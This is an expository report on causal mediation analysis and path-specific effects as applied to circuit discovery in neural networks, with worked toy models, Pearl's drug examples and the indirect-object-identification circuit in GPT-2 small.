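# Path-Specific Causal Effects and Circuit Discovery in Neural Networks

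## Neural networks as causal graphs

Circuit discovery is the attempt to find which internal parts of a trained neural network produce a given behaviour. Researchers run the network on a prompt, replace some of the numbers it computes, and measure how the output changes. If the replacement spoils an answer, they count the part that supplied those numbers as involved in producing it. A set of such parts, with the connections between them, is a circuit. Circuit discovery is part of mechanistic interpretability, the study of a network's internal computations. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traces the modern form of circuit discovery to the "Circuits" programme that Chris Olah and colleagues set out in 2020, which later researchers extended to language models.

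These are causal experiments, and causal mediation analysis already provides a theory for them. It measures how much of a cause's effect on an outcome passes through an intermediate variable, called the mediator. It separately defines the different quantities that a phrase like "the effect of this part" could refer to. These definitions apply to neural networks because a network's computation has the form of a structural causal model.

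### Structural causal models

A structural causal model describes a system by its variables and the functions that set their values. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) give the usual definition in *The Hydra Effect*. The model has exogenous variables U, whose values are set outside the model, and endogenous variables V, whose values are set inside it. It also has a set of functions F, with one function for each endogenous variable, which computes that variable's value from its parents, the variables that directly determine it. The last component is a probability distribution P(u) over the values of the exogenous variables. Drawing an arrow from each parent to each of its children gives the model's causal graph.

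An intervention, written do(Z = z′), replaces the function for Z with the constant z′. All other functions stay the same, so the change spreads to whatever depends on Z and leaves everything upstream alone. This is why a causal model is more than a list of equations. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Causal Models*, it entails the truth or probability of counterfactual claims about the system.

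Suppose a toy model has an input X, a mediator M = 2X and an outcome Y = (X + M)². When X = 1, M is 2 and Y is 9. The intervention do(M = 0) replaces the function M = 2X with the constant 0. If X stays at 1, Y becomes (1 + 0)² = 1. Y stays above 0 because X also enters the function for Y directly.

Every part of a neural network fits the definition. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, writes a small network as H₁ = f₁(X), H₂ = f₂(H₁), Y = f₃(H₂). The input X is exogenous. The activations H₁ and H₂, which are the values the layers compute, are endogenous, as is the output Y, and the layers are the functions. Setting a neuron to zero, or replacing its value with the one it had on another input, is an intervention in the sense defined above. The textbook version of the model, for instance in the Oxford lecture notes *Chapter 7 Structural causal models*, gives every function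 its own noise term, but a standard network has none. For a fixed input and intervention, a forward pass always gives the same output, so the only randomness comes from the choice of prompts.

Someone studying a neural network knows its causal model "with complete certainty", in the words of McGrath and colleagues, down to the individual parameters, and can rerun the same input under as many interventions as resources allow. An epidemiologist, by contrast, has to argue for a causal graph and sees each patient under only one treatment. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) argue in *Causal Abstraction* that the low-level causal facts about a network are known but opaque, and that the open problem is to determine when a simpler account, in terms a person can follow, is faithful to them.

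Treating a network's computation as a causal model defines what it means to intervene on it. This does not imply that the network has learned the causes of anything in the world, a point that *Causal Mechanism Reduction* (2026) makes explicitly. Researchers also have to choose the variables. In *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026) note that a node in the graph can be a neuron, an attention head, a whole layer or some grouping of these, and that the choice affects what a study finds. The nodes here will mostly be components, which are parts, such as attention heads, whose output a researcher can replace.

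### Transformers and the residual stream

Nearly all the networks in this literature are transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector of numbers for each token position. This running vector is the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe it as a communication channel: it does no processing itself, and at any depth it is simply the sum of the token's initial embedding and everything that earlier layers have added. A layer updates it in two steps,

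x ← x + (sum of the outputs of the attention heads on x)

x ← x + (output of the MLP on x).

An attention head moves information between positions. It sets its attention weights by comparing a query vector from the current position with key vectors from that position and earlier ones. It then adds a mixture of value vectors, weighted towards the best-matching positions, to the current position. An MLP, or multilayer perceptron, is a small network that works on one position at a time. A normalisation step rescales the stream before each attention head or MLP reads it.

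Every component's output stays in the residual stream's sum, so each head has an edge to every later component that can read it, as Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) point out in *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* No single head or MLP carries all the information from the input to the output. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) stress in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* that the residual connection carries information past every component, and that the other heads in a layer also carry information past any one head. Together, these routes around a component form its bypass. The toy model has the same structure, with X as the stream, M as a component that adds to it, and the squaring as the layers above. Because of the bypass, replacing a component's activation never cuts the output off from the prompt, and the result depends partly on what the bypass is carrying at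 the time.

After the last layer, a matrix turns the final vector into one score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function converts these logits into probabilities for the next token. Adding the same constant to all the logits leaves the probabilities unchanged, so a single logit means little and researchers usually measure the difference between two. The logit difference between "Mary" and "John" equals the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. A difference of 0 means the two are equally likely, and 3.56 means "Mary" is about 35 times as likely. The logit difference is also convenient because, if one holds the final normalisation fixed, each component adds a separate share to it.

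Using the difference as the outcome also hides components that raise both names equally, even though they help make the next word a name. Lieberum and colleagues faced the same trade-off with multiple-choice questions, where comparing only the letters A to D hides the components that pick out those four letters from the rest of the vocabulary. The experimenter chooses the outcome Y, and the measured effects are specific to that choice.

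### The indirect object identification task

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien et al., 2022; ICLR 2023) describes the best-known circuit in a language model. It studies how GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads, completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...". The correct continuation is the indirect object, "Mary", so the task is called indirect object identification (IOI). One way to solve it is to list the names so far, remove any that occurs twice, and output the one that remains. Across 100,000 such sentences, the model gave the indirect object a higher logit than the repeated name 99.3% of the time, with a mean logit difference of 3.56.

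Finding the parts responsible requires a second prompt that lacks the information the task depends on. Wang and colleagues kept the template and put in three unrelated names, as in "When Alice and Peter went to the store, Susan gave a drink to". The sentence is still grammatical, but no name occurs twice and no single answer stands out. The original sentence is the clean prompt, a, and the altered one is the counterfactual prompt, a′. Other alterations are possible, such as swapping the two original names. Sheng and Fu (2026) observe in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* that the choice of alteration can change which heads appear necessary.

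The resulting circuit contains 26 of the model's 144 heads, in seven groups. In the table, 9.6 means head 6 in layer 9, counting from zero.

| Group | Heads | Role in the example sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token heads | 2.2, 4.11 | Copy information about the first "John" onto the next word, "went" |
| Duplicate-token heads | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | At the second "John", attend to the first and signal a repetition |
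| Induction heads | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | At the second "John", attend to "went" and give the same signal by another route |
| S-inhibition heads | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | At the final "to", pick up that signal and steer the name movers away from "John" |
| Name mover heads | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | At the final "to", attend to "Mary" and raise its logit |
| Negative name mover heads | 10.7, 11.10 | Attend to names in the same way but lower their logits |
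| Backup name mover heads | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | Largely idle, until someone disables the name movers |

The evidence for some of these roles is stronger than for others. Wang and colleagues tested whether the name movers copy names by applying each head's output matrices to the representation of a name. The same name was among the five highest-scoring tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. They also separated the signals that the S-inhibition heads transmit by patching in activations from sentences in which the identity of the repeated name, or its position, was different. Position mattered more. Reversing the position signal alone changed the logit difference from 3.55 to −0.99, so the model now gave "John" the higher logit. The purpose of the negative name movers is unknown, though they may guard against overconfident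 errors. Heads 0.10, 5.8 and 5.9 in the table show only a less distinct version of the attention pattern their group is named after.

Researchers still test new methods on the IOI circuit in GPT-2 small, although the model is tiny by current standards. Vaidyanathan and colleagues regard the circuit as the closest thing to ground truth in a realistic language model and the most common benchmark for methods that locate important components. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) uses the IOI task because a single token decides success and the templates vary in controlled ways. However, the circuit is now so well known that an AI agent that "discovers" it may have seen it in its training data. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) reproduces an answer in which GPT-5 describes the main head groups from the published literature, though it wrongly credits the IOI paper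 to Anthropic instead of researchers at Redwood Research and Berkeley.

### What a circuit claim says

*Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) formally defines a network as a graph G = (N, E) of components and connections, and a circuit as a subgraph C = (N_C, E_C). This definition doesn't specify what researchers claim about a subgraph when they call it a circuit, and in practice their claims differ considerably in strength.

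The weakest claim is that a component matters, for example that head 9.9 contributes to the IOI answer. Even this claim is ambiguous, because we can measure the contribution by removing it on the clean prompt and seeing what is lost, or by supplying it on the counterfactual prompt and seeing what is recovered. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) describes a loss as showing that the component is necessary and a recovery as showing that it is sufficient. The loss and the recovery can differ in size. In the toy model, let X = 1 be the clean input and X = 0 the counterfactual one. Setting M to 0 on the clean input lowers Y from 9 to 1, and setting M to 2 on the counterfactual input raises Y from 0 to 4, so either 8 or 4 could reasonably be called "the effect of M".

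A stronger claim is that a component affects the behaviour along a particular path, for example that the S-inhibition heads influence the answer through the name movers' queries. Showing that a component matters does not establish this, because it may act along a different path. Testing the claim requires changing what one component passes to another while leaving its other connections as they were. This is easy in a transformer because the input to each component, before normalisation, is a sum. To change only what A passes to B, Lieberum and colleagues subtract A's old output from B's input and add the new one.

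The strongest claim is that the subgraph is the mechanism, meaning that GPT-2 small does the task through these 26 heads, connected in this way. This is a claim about the heads outside the circuit as well as those in it. The usual test is to disable everything outside the circuit and measure how much of the behaviour remains. Wang and colleagues replaced the outside heads' activations with averages over three-name sentences and kept 87% of the logit difference, a shortfall of 0.46. But a smaller circuit, without the backup and negative heads, fell short by only about 0.1, which weakens the support this result gives the claim. Wang and colleagues also searched for sets of heads whose removal would affect the circuit and the full network differently, and found some for which the two differed by as much as 3.09. The MLPs kept running in all of these tests, although the model cannot do the task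 once all the MLPs after the first layer are removed.

A more general weakness of the test is that a circuit can pass it while being only part of the mechanism. Suppose a network contains two separate circuits and gives the answer if either one produces it. Each circuit passes the test alone, though neither is the whole mechanism. Sheng and Fu conclude that preserving a behaviour does not single out one circuit, and *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* adds that the standard workflow relies on the unstated assumption that there is a single mechanism to find.

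Asiaee proposes writing every reported score as an estimand, the exact quantity the measurement is meant to estimate, and specifying the populations of inputs and interventions. This makes it clear that a claim about a component and a claim about a whole circuit are averages of different scores, and that changing the interventions changes the claim.

Each strength of claim needs a measured quantity that would make it true. The candidate quantities are comparisons among a few kinds of outcome. Y(a) and Y(a′) are the outcomes the network produces on the two prompts without intervention. In mixed outcomes such as Y(a, M(a′)), the prompt is a but the mediator takes the value it has under a′.

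## Direct, indirect and path-specific effects

Mixed outcomes such as Y(a, M(a′)) entered causal analysis because the usual way to isolate a direct effect, holding other variables fixed, does not work for an indirect one. *Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2001) gives the example of a drug that causes headaches. Patients with headaches tend to take aspirin, which may affect the disease or change how well the drug works. The drug can therefore affect the disease directly or through aspirin. To isolate the direct effect, researchers can give every patient the same dose of aspirin and compare those who get the drug with those who don't. Because aspirin intake is the same in both groups, any difference in recovery must come from the drug's direct effect.

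No equivalent experiment isolates the indirect effect. Researchers would have to block the direct connection from drug to disease while still letting the drug change aspirin intake, but the direct connection has no variable on it to hold fixed. Holding the drug fixed would stop both effects.

Social scientists long got around this by subtracting the direct effect from the total effect and counting the remainder as indirect. Pearl (2014), in *Interpretation and Identification of Causal Mediation*, explains why this works in linear models. If M = A and Y = A + 2M, raising A from 0 to 1 raises Y by 3. With M fixed at any value, the same change raises Y by 1, so the indirect effect is 2. Multiplying the coefficients along the path from A to M to Y also gives 1 × 2 = 2.

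Subtraction fails once the input and the mediator interact. Suppose that

M = A, Y = A + 2M + 3AM,

with a = 1 as the clean input and a′ = 0 as the counterfactual one. The total effect is now 6 − 0 = 6. With M fixed at m, changing A from 0 to 1 raises Y by 1 + 3m, so the direct effect depends on the chosen m. It is 1 if m = 0 and 4 if m = 1, and subtraction leaves either 5 or 2. It can even produce an indirect effect where none exists. If M were always 1, whatever the input, the total effect would be 6 − 2 = 4. Subtracting the direct effect at m = 0 would leave 3, although A would have no influence on M at all.

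### Controlled and natural effects

The direct effect with the mediator fixed at a chosen value m is the controlled direct effect:

CDE(m) = Y(a, m) − Y(a′, m).

A doctor deciding whether patients on the drug should take aspirin needs this quantity both with aspirin and without it. A manufacturer that wants to eliminate the headaches needs to know instead whether the drug would still work without them. If the drug stopped causing headaches, each patient would take as much aspirin as they do when not on the drug, and that amount varies between patients because people also get headaches for other reasons. Pearl therefore defines the natural direct effect as the effect of the drug when each patient's aspirin intake stays at what it would be without the drug.

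The two kinds of direct effect can differ even for one person. Pearl imagines a patient who takes aspirin only when on the drug, and who benefits from the drug only when also taking aspirin. The controlled direct effect is positive if the patient must take aspirin and zero if the patient must avoid it. The natural direct effect is zero, because this patient takes no aspirin when untreated. In a simple model without confounding, the average natural direct effect is an average of the controlled direct effects, weighted by how often each mediator value occurs under a′.

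Researchers can measure both kinds of direct effect in a neural network. They get a controlled direct effect by setting an attention head's output to zero on both the clean and counterfactual prompts and comparing the results. For a natural direct effect, they run the clean prompt with the head's output taken from the counterfactual prompt, then compare the result with an ordinary run on the counterfactual prompt.

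Natural effects also solve the original problem, because they include an indirect effect. In the thought experiment that defines it, researchers withhold the drug and give each patient the amount of aspirin they would have taken on the drug. Any change in recovery must then come through aspirin, since nobody is taking the drug. The outcome is Y(a′, M(a)), and a mixed outcome like this is called a nested counterfactual.

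Both natural effects are useful for deciding how to address hiring discrimination. Pearl quotes a US court ruling on whether an employer would have acted the same way if the employee had been of a different race or sex "and everything else had been the same". This is a question about a natural direct effect. If x′ is a male applicant and x a female one, the natural direct effect is how much male hiring would change if employers treated men's applications as though women had sent them, which bears on whether to make hiring blind to gender. The natural indirect effect is how much male hiring would change if men had the qualifications that women have, which bears on whether to reform education.

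Robins and Greenland proposed these quantities before Pearl did. In *Identifiability and exchangeability for direct and indirect effects* (1992), they studied how to separate the two kinds of effect and introduced the terms "pure" and "total". They also showed that, when an exposure and a mediator interact, even a trial that randomises both cannot separate direct from indirect effects. In a 2014 article, Pearl blames this result for nine years in which researchers abandoned natural effects as having no empirical content. The obstacle is that each patient receives only one treatment, a limit that does not apply to neural networks.

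### Pure and total effects

The natural direct effect above keeps the mediator at its a′ value, but one could instead keep it at its a value while changing the rest of the input. Similarly, for the indirect effect, the mediator can change while everything else stays at a′ or at a. An effect is called pure if whatever stays constant has its a′ value, and total if it has its a value. The total indirect effect is therefore different from the total effect, which is the whole effect of the input.

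All the definitions use the same four outcomes. In the example, M is 1 under a and 0 under a′, so

- Y(a) = 1 + 2 + 3 = 6
- Y(a, M(a′)) = 1 + 0 + 0 = 1
- Y(a′, M(a)) = 0 + 2 + 0 = 2
- Y(a′) = 0.

| Effect | Definition | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Total effect | Y(a) − Y(a′) | 6 − 0 = 6 |
| Pure indirect effect | Y(a′, M(a)) − Y(a′) | 2 − 0 = 2 |
| Total indirect effect | Y(a) − Y(a, M(a′)) | 6 − 1 = 5 |
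| Pure direct effect | Y(a, M(a′)) − Y(a′) | 1 − 0 = 1 |
| Total direct effect | Y(a) − Y(a′, M(a)) | 6 − 2 = 4 |

Each definition applies to a single pair of prompts, and studies usually report an average over many pairs.

The total effect splits into a direct and an indirect part in two ways. Robins, Richardson and Shpitser (2020), in *An Interventionist Approach to Mediation Analysis*, trace both to Robins and Greenland:

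total effect = total indirect effect + pure direct effect (6 = 5 + 1)

total effect = total direct effect + pure indirect effect (6 = 4 + 2).

Going from Y(a′) to Y(a) requires changing both the mediator and the rest of the input, and the two equations correspond to the two possible orders. Changing the rest of the input first takes Y from 0 to 1, which is the pure direct effect. Changing the mediator then takes Y from 1 to 6, which is the total indirect effect. In the other order, changing the mediator takes Y from 0 to 2, and changing the rest of the input takes it from 2 to 6. Each equation comes from adding and subtracting one of the mixed outcomes.

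The pure direct and pure indirect effects sum to 3, and the total direct and total indirect effects sum to 9, but the total effect is 6. The first sum omits the interaction term 3AM, and the second includes it twice. Without this term, as in the linear model above, the pure and total versions would be equal, and either direct effect plus either indirect effect would give the total effect.

Studies often express an indirect effect as a share of the total effect. In the example, this "share mediated" is 2/6, or 33%, using the pure indirect effect and 5/6, or 83%, using the total indirect effect. Both figures are correct. Pearl describes the pure version as the extent to which mediation explains the response. The mediator's change alone produces 33% of the effect. He describes the total version as the extent to which the response is owed to mediation. If the mediator could not respond to the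 input, 83% of the effect would disappear.

The mediator's share of the effect can fall outside the range of 0% to 100%. If the interaction term were −2AM instead of 3AM, the four outcomes would be Y(a) = 1, Y(a, M(a′)) = 1, Y(a′, M(a)) = 2 and Y(a′) = 0. The total effect would be 1, the pure indirect effect 2 and the total indirect effect 0. A study could then report that the mediator carries 200% of the effect or none of it, depending on which indirect effect it used.

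Suppose that, in Pearl's aspirin example, neither the drug nor aspirin treats the disease alone, but the patient given the drug also takes aspirin and recovers. The total effect is this recovery. The pure direct and pure indirect effects are both zero because each measures one treatment without the other, so anyone who measured only pure effects would conclude that neither route did anything. The total direct and total indirect effects each equal the entire recovery.

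### Two meanings of "natural indirect effect"

Researchers use the name "natural indirect effect" for both the pure and the total indirect effect. Pearl uses it for the pure indirect effect, which is 2 in the example, while the epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele uses it for the total indirect effect, which is 5. The same ambiguity appears in interpretability papers. Vaidyanathan and colleagues, who study interactions in transformers, follow VanderWeele because they consider the corresponding experiment more common in practice. In that experiment, a researcher runs the clean prompt and replaces a component's activation with its value on the counterfactual prompt. A reader who knows the term from Pearl would expect the reverse experiment, in which the researcher runs the counterfactual prompt and inserts an activation from the clean one.

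Pearl objects to the total version because it does not describe the same direction of change as the total and direct effects. The pure indirect effect starts from a′ and introduces the mediator's new value. The total indirect effect starts from a and removes that value, so it equals the negative of the pure indirect effect of the reverse change, from a to a′. In the example, the reverse change has a pure indirect effect of 1 − 6 = −5, so the total indirect effect is 5. Pearl also considers the total version redundant, since it can be defined as the total effect minus the natural direct effect. Its advantage is that it and the natural direct effect always sum to the total effect.

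Daniel, De Stavola and colleagues (2014), in *Causal Mediation Analysis with Multiple Mediators*, regard the choice between pure and total effects as somewhat arbitrary in many contexts, and write "pure natural" or "total natural" to make clear which they mean. The choice is less arbitrary when a′ is a natural starting point, such as the standard treatment in a trial of a new one. The pure effects then measure what the new treatment would change against the background of the standard one. A counterfactual prompt is rarely a natural starting point. In the IOI study, for instance, the three-name sentences were used to remove information, and the behaviour under study occurs on the clean prompt. Interpretability researchers therefore have a reason to consider the total effects too.

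From here on, this report uses "pure" and "total" instead of "natural", and defines all effects for the change from a′ to a. The direction matters when comparing papers, because swapping the two labels turns each pure effect into the negative of the corresponding total effect. For example, Robins and colleagues use a for the baseline and a′ for the changed value, so their Y(a′, M(a)) is Y(a, M(a′)) here.

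### Effects along chosen paths

A direct effect combines the influence along every path that bypasses the mediator, and an indirect effect combines the influence along every path through it. Many circuit claims are narrower than either, such as the claim that S-inhibition heads act through the name movers' queries.

Pearl handles such claims by changing what passes along a connection instead of fixing a variable. Suppose A affects Z, both A and Z affect W, and both Z and W affect Y. To find the effect of changing A from a′ to a along the path A → Z → W → Y, we cannot hold Z or W fixed, since both have to change for the effect to reach Y. Instead, we choose which values each function receives. We compute W from A = a′ and the value Z takes when A = a. We then compute Y from this value of W and the value Z takes when A = a′. The path-specific effect is the resulting value of Y minus Y(a′),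 the value Y takes when A = a′.

The general definition works the same way. One begins by choosing the set of connections to study, which Avin, Shpitser and Pearl (2005), in *Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects*, call the effect subgraph, g. For each variable Vᵢ, this choice divides the parents into those whose connection to Vᵢ lies in g and those whose connection lies outside it. One then replaces the variable's function fᵢ with

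fᵢ*(parents in g) = fᵢ(parents in g, parents outside g at their a′ values).

The a′ values come from the original model. The path-specific effect is the total effect of changing a′ to a in the modified model. Under a′, the modified model gives the same output as the original, so the effect equals the modified model's output under a minus Y(a′).

A connection outside g is called "blocked", but it still carries the value it had under a′. A variable's new value can pass along one connection while its old value passes along another, which no intervention on the variable itself could achieve.

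A model with a single mediator has three connections: A → M, M → Y and A → Y. If g consists of A → M and M → Y, the direct connection A → Y carries a′, and the modified model's output is Y(a′, M(a)). The path-specific effect is then the pure indirect effect, which is 2. If g consists of A → Y alone, Y receives the old value of M, and the path-specific effect is the pure direct effect, which is 1. If g contains all three connections, the path-specific effect is the total effect, which is 6.

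The total indirect effect is the total effect minus the path-specific effect along A → Y, or 6 − 1 = 5. The total direct effect is the total effect minus the pure indirect effect, or 6 − 2 = 4. Vaidyanathan and colleagues apply the same definitions to transformers. A component's pure indirect effect is the path-specific effect with its bypass blocked, and its pure direct effect is the path-specific effect with the connection from the component to the residual stream blocked.

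Like pure effects, path-specific effects do not generally sum to the total effect, and the problem grows quickly with the number of paths. Daniel and colleagues work through an example in which heavy drinking affects blood pressure, with body mass index and a liver enzyme as mediators. If one mediator can affect the other, there are four paths: one through neither, one through each alone, and one through both. When measuring the effect along one path, a researcher can set each of the other three to its a or a′ value, so every path effect has 2³ = 8 versions.

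Each of the four path effects has eight versions, so choosing one version per path gives 8⁴ = 4,096 possible sums. Only 24 of these equal the total effect, one for each of the 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 orders in which one can switch the paths from a′ to a, one at a time. In each of the 24 sums, exactly one path effect is the type that Avin and colleagues define, with all the other paths at a′. If a researcher measures every path that way and divides each result by the sum, the percentages are not shares of the total effect. The same is true of a table of path effects for a circuit, unless the researcher chose versions that add up to the total effect.

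### The AZT example

Avin and colleagues illustrate the definition with AZT, a harsh drug for AIDS patients. In their simplified model, AZT causes pneumonia and severe headaches. Patients with pneumonia may receive antibiotics, and patients with headaches may take painkillers. AZT, pneumonia, antibiotics and painkillers all affect survival directly, while headaches affect it only through the painkillers. The connections are therefore

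- AZT → pneumonia → antibiotics → survival
- AZT → headaches → painkillers → survival
- pneumonia → survival
- AZT → survival.

Let a mean that the patient receives AZT and a′ that the patient does not. Survival is S(A, P, B, K), where A is AZT, P is pneumonia, B is antibiotics and K is painkillers. Each effect in the table is the outcome in its row minus S(a′), survival without AZT.

| Effect of AZT on survival | Connections that carry a′ values | Outcome |
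|---|---|---|
| Total effect | None | S(a, P(a), B(a), K(a)) |
| Pure direct effect | All except AZT → survival | S(a, P(a′), B(a′), K(a′)) |
| Pure indirect effect | AZT → survival | S(a′, P(a), B(a), K(a)) |
| Effect without the change in painkillers | Painkillers → survival | S(a, P(a), B(a), K(a′)) |
| Effect without the change in antibiotics | Antibiotics → survival | S(a, P(a), B(a′), K(a)) |

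The pure direct effect is what AZT would do for survival if it had no side effects. The pure indirect effect is what the side effects, and the treatments for them, would do to a patient who never took AZT. Both are path-specific effects. The direct effect keeps only the connection from AZT to survival, and the indirect effect keeps all the other connections.

The last two rows are neither direct nor indirect effects of AZT. Avin and colleagues introduce the antibiotics row to study whether antibiotics and AZT interact in a way that harms patients. They propose comparing it with the total effect. The difference between the two is

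S(a, P(a), B(a), K(a)) − S(a, P(a), B(a′), K(a)),

which is how much survival changes when antibiotic use responds to AZT and everything else is already at its a value. So although the effect in the table keeps the blocked connection at a′, the comparison they are interested in is a total effect of the antibiotics route. The path-specific definition can express both versions, provided one states which connections are in g and what one subtracts.

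Only the antibiotics row needs a variable to take two values at once, though the painkiller row looks similar. Headaches affect survival only through painkillers, so blocking painkillers → survival has the same result as blocking AZT → headaches. The whole branch then behaves as though the patient had not taken AZT. Blocking antibiotics → survival is equivalent to blocking pneumonia → antibiotics, but not to blocking AZT → pneumonia, because pneumonia also affects survival directly and that connection is still in g. Pneumonia must therefore take its a value in its direct effect on survival and its a′ value in its effect on antibiotics. Avin and colleagues call such a variable a recanting witness. The effect is still well defined when one exists, but even unlimited experiments on patients cannot in general determine its size.

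## Identification in populations and inside a network

A precisely defined effect can still be impossible to determine from data. An estimand is identified if the available data and the assumptions of the causal model together determine its value. To show that an estimand is not identified, Avin and colleagues construct two models that satisfy the same assumptions and generate the same data but give the estimand different values. More data of the same kind cannot help, because both models would generate it.

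*On the Causal Interpretation of Randomized Interventional Indirect Effects* (Miles, 2022) points out that an individual's indirect effect is never identified, because researchers see only one of M(a) and M(a′). Researchers therefore estimate averages. A randomised trial gives the averages of Y(a) and Y(a′), but no patient in either arm has the mixed outcome Y(a, M(a′)). In the aspirin example, this outcome is the patient's recovery on the drug with the aspirin intake they would have had without the drug.

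### The mediation formula

Pearl showed in 2001 that researchers can still calculate the average of this mixed outcome if they make enough assumptions. Andrews and Didelez (2020), in *Insights into the "cross-world" independence assumption of causal mediation analysis*, set these out. Three are no-confounding conditions, each concerning one treatment at a time. Let x be either a or a′, let m be any value of the mediator, and read ⊥ as "is independent of":

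- M(x) ⊥ A
- Y(x, m) ⊥ A
- Y(x, m) ⊥ M(x), among patients with A = x.

Randomising the treatment guarantees the first two assumptions. The third fails if something unmeasured, such as the severity of the illness, affects both aspirin use and recovery. Researchers usually try to satisfy it by comparing patients with similar measured characteristics.

The remaining assumption is cross-world independence:

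Y(a, m) ⊥ M(a′) for every m.

In the example, how a patient on the drug would respond to a given amount of aspirin must be unrelated to how much aspirin the same patient would take without the drug. The name refers to the different "worlds" the two variables belong to, one where the patient gets the drug and one where they don't.

The derivation takes three steps, with E for an average and P for a probability:

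E[Y(a, M(a′))] = Σₘ E[Y(a, m) | M(a′) = m] × P(M(a′) = m)

= Σₘ E[Y(a, m)] × P(M(a′) = m)

= Σₘ E[Y | A = a, M = m] × P(M = m | A = a′).

The first line groups patients by the mediator value they would have under a′ and averages over the groups. The second uses cross-world independence to drop the condition M(a′) = m, since belonging to a group carries no information about Y(a, m). The third uses the no-confounding conditions to replace both counterfactual quantities with observable ones, namely recovery among treated patients whose mediator was m and how often m occurred among the untreated. This line is the mediation formula. It also requires positivity, meaning that every mediator value that occurs under a′ must sometimes occur under a.

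Suppose 20% of patients take aspirin when off the drug, and aspirin interferes with the drug, so that 60% of treated patients recover with aspirin and 90% without it. The formula gives 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.84. If 50% of patients recover without the drug, the average pure direct effect is 0.84 − 0.50 = 0.34.

### Independent errors and single-world models

Pearl's model implies cross-world independence because it gives each variable its own error term and assumes that these terms are independent. Steen and Vansteelandt (2018), in *Graphical models for mediation analysis*, explain the connection. If M = f_M(A, ε_M) and Y = f_Y(A, M, ε_Y), then

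M(a′) = f_M(a′, ε_M) and Y(a, m) = f_Y(a, m, ε_Y).

With a, a′ and m fixed, M(a′) depends only on ε_M, and Y(a, m) depends only on ε_Y. If these error terms are independent, the two counterfactuals are too, even though no one could observe both in the same patient.

James Robins and Thomas Richardson object that no experiment on the treatment and the mediator could test cross-world independence. They prefer "single-world" models, which assume independence only between variables under the same intervention. Researchers can test such assumptions by randomising both the drug and aspirin, then comparing recovery in each of the four arms with recovery among patients who ended up with the same combination when only the drug was randomised. Any difference reveals confounding. To test cross-world independence, they would have to record how much aspirin a patient takes without the drug, return the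 patient to exactly the initial state, and then give the drug with that amount of aspirin. Robins and Greenland called this a crossover trial without carryover effects, and it is rarely possible with people.

The dispute matters because cross-world independence can fail even when all the testable conditions hold. In an example from Andrews and Didelez, knee surgery improves walking speed, which improves quality of life. A gene slows walking by damaging the knee joint and also makes surgical scars heal badly. Without surgery, there are no scars, so the gene affects quality of life only through walking speed. With surgery, the joint is artificial, so the gene no longer affects walking speed and affects quality of life only through scarring. The gene therefore doesn't confound walking speed and quality of life under either treatment. But it affects both M(a′), walking speed without surgery,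 and Y(a, m), quality of life with surgery, so the two are dependent and the mediation formula gives the wrong answer.

Robins and colleagues construct a similar case about a treatment for river blindness, in reply to the claim that no realistic process could satisfy their model but violate Pearl's. They accept that finding no confounding in a four-arm trial should make cross-world independence more credible, but such a finding cannot establish it.

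Others question whether the mixed outcome is meaningful. *Symmetries and Causality* (2026) derives the mediation formula without counterfactuals, and doubts that a counterfactual has meaning if full experimental knowledge cannot identify it.

### Alternatives to cross-world independence

Researchers who reject the assumption can still calculate bounds. When the mediator and outcome are both binary, each mediator value m contributes at least

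max(0, P(M(a′) = m) + P(Y(a, m) = 1) − 1)

to the average of Y(a, M(a′)), and at most the smaller of the two probabilities. In the aspirin example, the 20% of patients who take aspirin off the drug might all be people who would not recover on the drug with aspirin, or all people who would. They contribute between 0 and 0.2. The other 80% contribute between 0.7 and 0.8. The average therefore lies between 0.7 and 1, and the pure direct effect between 0.2 and 0.5. Here the bounds at least show that the direct effect is positive, though with other data they often include zero. *Partial Identification under Causal Orders by Linear Programming* (2026) develops a way to compute such bounds for nested counterfactuals more generally.

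A second option is to divide the treatment into parts. Robins and colleagues use the example of smoking, which exposes people to nicotine and to other toxins. Suppose that nicotine affects heart attacks only by raising blood pressure, and that the other toxins do not affect blood pressure. Someone who switched to nicotine-free cigarettes would then have the blood pressure of a non-smoker and, in every other respect, the exposure of a smoker. Their outcome would be Y(a, M(a′)), with a for smoking and a′ for not smoking, but it would result from an ordinary intervention in a single world. If there is no unmeasured confounding, the mediation formula can predict this outcome from data in which nobody smoked nicotine-free cigarettes, and a future trial could test the prediction. This approach, known as separable treatments, works only if the treatment has parts that act along different paths.

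The third option changes the estimand. Let C stand for characteristics measured before treatment. For each patient, G(a′) is a value drawn at random from the distribution of M(a′) among patients with the same C. Given C, the draw must be independent of everything else about the patient, including the patient's own M(a′) and Y(a, m). G(a) is a similar draw from the distribution of M(a). The randomised interventional effects are

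indirect: E[Y(a, G(a))] − E[Y(a, G(a′))]

direct: E[Y(a, G(a′))] − E[Y(a′, G(a′))].

G(a′) and M(a′) have the same distribution, but M(a′) is the value this particular patient would have, while G(a′) could come from any similar patient. The two effects sum to E[Y(a, G(a))] − E[Y(a′, G(a′))]. This sum can differ from the ordinary total effect because E[Y(a, G(a))] can differ from E[Y(a)]. But the two effects need no cross-world assumption, and data can identify them even when the treatment affects a confounder of the mediator and outcome, provided researchers measure that confounder.

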